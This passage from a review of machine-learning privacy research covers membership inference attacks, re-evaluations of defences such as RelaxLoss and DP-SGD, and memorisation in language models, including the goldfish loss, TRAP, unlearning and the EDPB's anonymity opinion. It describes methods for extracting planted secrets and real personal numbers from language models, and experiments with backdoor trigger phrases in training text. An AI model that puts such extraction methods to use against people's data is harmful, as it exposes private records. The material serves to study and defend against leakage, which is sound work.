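| CIFAR-100, VGG | 41.4% | 41.4% | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
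| Tissue images | 77.1% | 78.4% | 67.1% | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 55.3% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Purchase100 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 65.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% |

The fixed attacks' scores of 50.0% are misleading. The defended VGG network on CIFAR-100 correctly classified 99.7% of its training pictures and 41.4% of new ones, so even the top-label attack would be right 79% of the time. RelaxLoss had probably moved the losses of members and non-members to the same side of the old threshold. The adaptive results still show a clear improvement on most of the datasets, with no loss of top-label accuracy.

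### How an average hides exposed people

All these attack accuracies are averages over many records. Suppose a model is trained on data from 25,000 people, and an attack always identifies 100 of them as members. It flags everyone else, member or not, with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The attack then identifies about 0.5% of members, and its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members is 50.2%. Judged by that average, the model looks almost perfectly private, even though the attack exposes those 100 people every time.

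Exposure also varies between examples in real data. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack identified 4% of members on average when set to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of non-members. When they applied the same limit to each image separately, it identified the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it.

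The most exposed images included people labelled "truck" and a ship on land. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a definition of memorisation that explains why. It is the probability that a model gives an example its training label when the example is in the training data, minus the probability when it is not. A person labelled "truck" can score near 1 because the model is unlikely to predict that label without training on that image, whereas an ordinary truck scores near zero because the model can learn its label from other trucks.

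The attack, LiRA, accounts for these differences between examples. The attacker trains other models with and without an example and records each model's score for it, which is usually based on the loss. Suppose the scores average 2 with the example and −2 without it, both with a spread of 1. A score of 1 from the target model is then about 55 times more likely if the example was in its training data. The attacker can therefore identify a mislabelled image as a member even when its loss would be high for an ordinary image.

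### Re-testing the defences

Aerni and colleagues tested RelaxLoss and four other kinds of defence on CIFAR-10:

- HAMP, which *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) proposes, trains a model to be less confident and randomises the confidence scores it reports.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The final model learns each example's answer only from models that did not train on that example.
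- Data-free distillation trains the final model on synthetic images labelled by a model that saw the private ones.
- Self-supervised learning learns features from images without using their labels, then trains a simple classifier on top. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

The evaluation used 64 models per defence, because repeating the 20,000-model experiment for each one would have taken too much computation. It added 500 canaries, examples designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones, and each canary was in the training data of half the models. Most canaries were images with random wrong labels. Self-supervised features do not depend on labels, so the canaries for defences that use them were pictures from ImageNet. For SELENA, the canaries were mislabelled images with duplicates that could carry the wrong label into the final model.

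They also adapted the attack to some defences. HAMP randomises confidence scores but keeps the top label, so the attacker submitted 18 shifted or flipped copies of each image and checked which ones the model classified correctly. Against self-supervised learning, the attacker had the encoder's weights and measured how similar its representations of altered copies were. For the other defences, they used ordinary LiRA.

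The last change was to compare the defences with more accurate DP-SGD models. In the original evaluations, no DP-SGD model had exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reached 88% and 91% by using newer training techniques and much less noise. The table shows the share of members identified when the attack wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

| Training | Task accuracy | Random images, standard attack | Canaries, strongest attack |
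|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
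| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation leaked the least of the heuristic defences on random images but nearly the most on canaries. RelaxLoss and high-accuracy DP-SGD looked equally private on random images, yet RelaxLoss exposed almost eight times as many canaries. Chen and colleagues had found RelaxLoss about 16% more accurate than DP-SGD at the same average leakage on CIFAR-10. The choice of privacy measure and the tuning of DP-SGD can therefore reverse the ranking of the two defences.

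DP-SGD's formal guarantees were meaningless at these settings, with ε above 3,000 for the medium model and above 100 million for the high-accuracy one. DP-SGD probably protected the canaries because it caps each example's influence separately. If the cap is 1, a mislabelled image with a gradient of size 20 affects the model no more than an ordinary image with a gradient of size 1. RelaxLoss controls only the average loss of a batch, so a few examples can still stand out.

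Aerni and colleagues conclude that no heuristic defence can compete with well-tuned DP-SGD. This holds clearly up to about 91% accuracy. Above that, SELENA was more accurate than the best DP-SGD model and leaked less on its canaries (52.7% against 63.2%). But SELENA's canaries leaked mainly when their duplicates were also in the training data, which happened half the time. When the duplicates were always present, the attack identified 99.7% of the canaries. No method in the table combined very high accuracy with good protection for the most exposed examples, and the experiments covered only one dataset.

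They did not test an information bottleneck, whose penalty is also an average over examples.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts Aerni and colleagues' conclusion without retesting it. Two papers from March 2026 question how much membership inference matters in practice.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that ordinary measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained model, remove much of LiRA's advantage without reducing accuracy. The examples that LiRA flags most confidently also vary from one run to the next, although its overall ranking of examples remains informative. This variation is a good reason not to rely on a single run, but it is weaker evidence against Aerni and colleagues' finding that exposure is uneven, which they based on thousands of models.

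Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, point out that most people an attacker might ask about are not members. If members make up a share p of them, the share of flagged people who really are members is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of members flagged and FPR the share of non-members flagged. Jebreel and colleagues set p at 10% and require a result of at least 95% before they treat an attack as a real threat. With the averages from the undefended CIFAR-10 models (4% and 0.1%), the result is 82%, so the attack fails their test. For the most exposed image it is 99%. At p = 1% the figures fall to 29% and 91%. The objection is therefore strong for a typical person but much weaker for the most exposed ones.

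They also argue that an attacker who knows only a few facts about someone can't be sure that a matching record is that person's, unless the data cover the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. LiRA is also hard to run because it requires training many extra models. These points matter less when the attacker already has the person's full record and copying the model takes little compute. Jebreel and colleagues also acknowledge that membership alone can be sensitive, as it is for a clinic's patients, and an employer or insurer could act on a guess only 80% likely to be right.

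## Regularisation and forgetting in language models

Membership inference reveals only that a record was in the training data, but a language model can also repeat the record itself. Training pushes the model to assign high probability to each next token of its training text. If that text contains someone's phone number, the model may complete the number for anyone who types the words that came before it.

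In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed this with a small network of about 600,000 weights that predicts text one character at a time. They added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news, and stopped training when the loss on new text was lowest. When they entered "My social security number is 078-", the network's most likely continuation was the rest of the number.

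### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

To measure memorisation, Carlini and colleagues plant a random secret in the training text, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, they rank all the numbers they could have planted by the probability the model gives them. The exposure of the planted number is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

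There are a billion nine-digit candidates, so the first term is 29.9 bits. A planted number that ranks first has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one that ranks 1,000th has 19.9. A number absent from the training text would typically rank in the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of 1.

In one test, the planted number ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But high exposure does not mean an ordinary user would come across the secret. The planted number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so choosing the most likely character at each step would have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses exposure to study fine-tuned models, therefore measures recovery separately. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that explores the most promising partial numbers first. It found a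 fully memorised number in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

Carlini and colleagues also used this search on models they trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, and recovered three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they looked for. However, a secret is much harder to recover when the model trains on a large amount of other text. In a test of Smart Compose, Google's email completion model, they trained on a billion word sequences and planted one secret 10,000 times. Its exposure reached only 10 bits, far too low for the search to find it.

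### Ordinary regularisers and differential privacy

Overfitting does not explain these results. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on only 5% of the news text so that it would overfit, then tested regularisers on it. Weight decay lowered the loss on new text but had no effect on exposure. Dropout had no significant effect at rates up to 20%, and rates above 30% made the model less accurate.

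Early stopping did not help because memorisation happened too soon. In a run on 10% of the text, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 bits after three. In the run on 5%, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the loss on new text was lowest and early stopping would have ended training.

Training with a version of DP-SGD prevented memorisation. Carlini and colleagues estimated exposure from a fitted curve, so their estimates can slightly exceed the theoretical maximum.

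| Training | Loss on new text | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| ε = 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

An ε of a billion gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the search could no longer find the secret, probably because DP-SGD caps each example's influence, as in Aerni and colleagues' tests. Worse learning does not explain the result, since a network trained without differential privacy, using a less effective training algorithm, had a much higher loss (1.86) and still had an exposure of 9.5. The private models took 10 to 100 times as long to train.

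### Forgetting as training continues

These experiments trained the network on the secret in every pass over the data. Large language models process much of their training text only once or a few times, then train on a great deal of other text. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) used a three-step test to examine whether a model trained without any defence forgets early examples.

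1. Train one model on ordinary data and another on the same data plus some unusual extra examples.
2. Remove the extra examples and continue training both models on the ordinary data.
3. At intervals, run a privacy attack that tries to detect or recover the extra examples.

Their definition of forgetting depends on the attack used. A model has forgotten an example after k further steps if the attack's success has dropped to a chosen level, such as random guessing.

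All three kinds of model tested forgot. An image classifier trained on ImageNet processed the extra pictures ten times. Membership inference was then correct for nearly all the pictures it flagged, but ten passes through the data later (about 50,000 steps) it was correct for 65% of them. In a speech recognition model, planted phrases repeated 20 times had an exposure of 14 bits, which fell to 5.6 within 10,000 steps and to about 2 after another 40,000. In a language model with 110 million weights, exposure fell from about 2 to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

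The language model result is the least informative of the three because the model had hardly memorised the planted sequences to begin with. An exposure of 2 means that a sequence ranks only in the top quarter of the candidates.

Repetition slowed forgetting. In another ImageNet test, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for pictures the model had processed ten times. Even then, precision was higher than it was 200 steps after training for pictures processed only once. The model also forgot difficult pictures more slowly than easy ones.

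Jagielski and colleagues also constructed cases where forgetting fails. One uses k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of groups. If the data form three clusters but k-means is limited to two groups, it must merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single unusual point at the start can determine which neighbour, and later data do not reverse the choice. An attacker could tell from the final grouping, with 97% accuracy, whether that point had been present.

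Forgetting can also fail when the attacker knows everything that could vary in training. Someone who knows all the data and their order can repeat the training with and without an example, then check which result matches the real model. Jagielski and colleagues ran this attack on a small image classifier, and the attack was still 97% accurate 95 training passes after the example appeared. Randomness in the later examples makes the earlier one harder to detect. For the simple task of estimating an average, they prove an upper limit on the difference that remains between the two models after k further steps. The limit is proportional to 1/k, so doubling the number of steps halves it.

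The examples that a model processes last benefit least from this kind of forgetting. These are often fine-tuning data, such as hospital patient records used to adapt a general model to a specific task.

### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the training loss so that a model never learns a complete passage. Ordinary training penalises the model's error on every token. The goldfish loss leaves out about one token in k:

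loss = −average of log P(token | all earlier tokens), over the kept tokens only

In the sentence "Anna Berg moved to 14 Mill Lane in May", with each word as one token and k = 4, training might leave out "Berg" and "Mill" as prediction targets. The model still reads "Mill" when it learns to predict "Lane", but it never learns that "Mill" follows "14". If someone later enters "Anna Berg moved to 14", the model may generate "High" instead of "Mill", and its text then departs from the original.

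Training must leave out the same tokens every time, because if it chose them afresh on each pass, the model would eventually learn the whole sentence. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns the preceding 13 tokens into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Training leaves out the next token if that number is below 1/k. Copies of a news article on different websites then lose the same tokens, except near the start, where the preceding text differs.

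The protection is stronger for longer passages. Hans and colleagues suppose that a model correctly predicts each memorised token with probability 0.999 and each token left out of the loss with probability 0.95. With k = 3, the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly drops from 77% to 1%, but for 16 tokens it drops only from 98% to 75%. Personal details are often even shorter. If a phone number has four tokens and k = 4, there is a 32% chance that the loss includes all of them.

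In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss. Some partial recall remained with the goldfish loss. The word sequences that the model's output shared with the articles, allowing for gaps, were about twice as long as those for a model that had not trained on them. In a more realistic test, they trained a smaller model on 2,000 passages, each repeated 50 times, mixed with 20 billion tokens of other text. With the goldfish loss at k = 3 or 4, the overlap between the model's output and those passages was mostly similar to that of a model that had never trained on them.

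*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison with models of up to 8 billion weights. It measured copying with Rouge-L, a score for overlapping word sequences that is 1 for an exact copy. After 128 exposures to each passage, the largest ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most of them. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4, although their training left out only 2% of tokens.

The goldfish loss did not consistently lower scores on standard benchmarks. But the model learns from only some of the tokens it processes, so at k = 4 it has to process 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. A stronger attack, which kept 30 possible continuations at once, recovered little extra training text at k = 3 but more at larger values of k. One membership inference attack, which compares the model's error on a text with how far the text can be compressed, still identified more than 60% of training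 passages while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other passages.

### Regularisers, fine-tuning and unlearning compared

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares three regularisers with methods that act after training. The researchers trained small language models on Wikipedia text in which they had altered a few passages, either by making small random changes to tokens ("noise") or by replacing everything after a trigger phrase with one repeated token (a "backdoor"). They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced its altered ending exactly.

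- Spectral norm regularisation penalises weights that strongly amplify small changes in the input.
- Loss truncation drops the examples with the highest loss from each batch.
- Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for each training example and deletes them after training.
- Fine-tuning continues training on the unaltered data and corrected versions of the altered passages.
- BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method, looks for weights that the model needs to reproduce memorised passages but not other text, and deletes them.

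The table shows the percentage of altered passages each model reproduced, its perplexity on new text (lower is better) and the extra computing time.

| Method | Noise | Perplexity | Minutes | Backdoors | Perplexity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | – | 100% | 63.2 | – |
| Spectral norm | 16.5% | 57.6 | 40 | 16.5% | 57.6 | 3 |
| Loss truncation | 12.9% | 57.3 | 197 | 13.6% | 56.9 | 84 |
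| Example-tied dropout | 0% | Infinite | 43 | 0% | Infinite | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 51.8 | 61 | 0% | 57.9 | 63 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 | 2 | 0% | 71.9 | 15 |

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularisers are slow and cannot reliably prevent memorisation. The noise results support this, as two regularisers hardly changed memorisation and example-tied dropout prevented the model from learning ordinary text. For backdoors, however, the table shows that two regularisers cut memorisation from 100% to about 15% and improved perplexity, although Sakarvadia and colleagues write that neither substantially prevented it. The figures for these two methods are almost the same for noise and for backdoors, so they may contain an error.

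A regulariser clearly succeeded in one other test, on models that continue number sequences. Spectral norm regularisation reduced memorised noise from 34.7% to 0.05% and barely affected accuracy, but it added four hours of computing, compared with 27 seconds for fine-tuning and six seconds for BalancedSubnet.

BalancedSubnet also worked on a much larger model, Pythia 6.9B. The model initially reproduced 89.3% of a set of memorised passages. About four minutes of BalancedSubnet reduced this to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. But the method needs a list of the memorised passages and the regularisers do not, which is their main advantage when nobody knows what sensitive text the training data contain. The comparison left out DP-SGD and the goldfish loss.

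### Personal data in fine-tuned models

Early stopping helps more in fine-tuning than it did in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, but it protects rare secrets poorly. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,000 invented job applications. Twenty of these included a question about the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that the model could only memorise. When they trained on those 20 examples alone, the loss on new examples was lowest after one pass. When they trained on all 2,000 applications, the loss kept falling for about ten passes, because the model was still improving on the ordinary questions. By then the model had memorised the favourite numbers far more strongly.

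Their defence, also called TRAP, compares the model with a reference model trained on the other half of the data. For each token, it adds this penalty to the loss:

w × max(0, ln p_model − ln p_reference − ε)

Here p_model and p_reference are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct token, w is the weight of the penalty, and ε is a tolerance, usually zero, that is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. If the model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the penalty is 1.61w. At w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the usual pressure to make that digit more probable. If both models give the word "the" a probability of 0.6, there is no penalty, and the model learns from the word as usual.

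Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested TRAP on student essays containing names and contact details, and on clinical cases with invented patient identifiers added. They measured how well several scores could distinguish secrets in the training data from secrets that were not. Almost all the general-purpose methods they tried, including the goldfish loss, RelaxLoss, dropout and weight decay, left memorisation close to the undefended level. Differential privacy reduced it to the level of an untrained model, but lost most of the gains from fine-tuning. TRAP came close to the same level with little loss of performance.

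TRAP assumes each secret occurs in only one half of the data. If a phone number occurs in both, the reference model learns it too and the penalty disappears. Carlini and colleagues had run into the same problem when they tried to find secrets by comparing two models trained on separate data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

A regulariser can increase leakage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on documents containing names that were irrelevant to the task. The names were in the model's input, but it did not have to produce them. The regulariser alternated ordinary training with training on a loss that made some of the names less probable. They then gave the model the text that preceded other names and counted how many it completed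 correctly. For the hospital discharge summaries in the table, they also supplied each name's first letter.

| Training | Financial texts: accuracy | Names extracted | Discharge summaries: task score | Names extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.1% | 3,402 | 0.523 | 25 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 0.715 | 91 |
| Regulariser | 81.1% | 3,297 | 0.677 | 6,841 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 | 0.699 | 30 |
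| Unlearning | 76.2% | 2,717 | 0.673 | 31 |
| Preference training | 79.2% | 2,616 | 0.708 | 31 |

On the synthetic financial texts, the regulariser reduced extraction by 8%. The model could already complete 3,402 names before fine-tuning, so most of these extractions are not evidence that it memorised the fine-tuning data. On the discharge summaries, extraction rose from 91 occurrences of 15 different names to 6,841 occurrences of 142 names. This increase comes from a single run, and the counts for ordinary fine-tuning varied a lot between runs, though by far less than this. Szep and colleagues attribute the regulariser's weakness to its conflicting training goals.

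Unlearning and preference training, which rewards the model for masking personal details, generally had better trade-offs, but no method eliminated leakage. Differential privacy gave this model the most consistent protection on the discharge summaries but worked less well on larger models.

Recent studies disagree about how well repetition predicts extraction. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rises sharply once sensitive information has appeared a certain number of times, which varies between models and training runs. In the discharge summaries that Szep and colleagues studied, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. They suggest that context and usefulness for the task matter more. Names that occurred only in document headers were hard to extract even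 though they were frequent.

Most of these tests count exact matches, so they can miss information that a model would reveal in other words. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict what an attacker can learn by asking questions. Hans and colleagues' benchmarks are consistent with this, since adding Wikipedia articles to the training data improved answers to yes-or-no questions as much with the goldfish loss as with the ordinary one. The goldfish models apparently kept facts from the articles but not their exact wording. This is useful for general knowledge, but a model could retain a patient's diagnosis in the same way.

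### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

Whether a model retains personal data also matters legally, because EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024. The opinion sets out how those authorities should judge a claim that an AI model is anonymous.

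A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant, "for any data subject", that someone could extract training data about that person directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The training choices that authorities should examine include whether the developer used "regularisation methods to improve model generalisation and reduce overfitting" and, "crucially", whether it used effective privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy. The presence or absence of any one of these choices is not conclusive.

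This ordering fits the experimental evidence, because weight decay and dropout can improve generalisation while a planted secret remains fully extractable. The phrase "for any data subject" also sets a stricter standard than the average scores in many evaluations.

The EDPB also states that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It names attribute inference, membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training text among the attacks that developers could test for. An authority may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use, because the downloadable model faces more kinds of attack.
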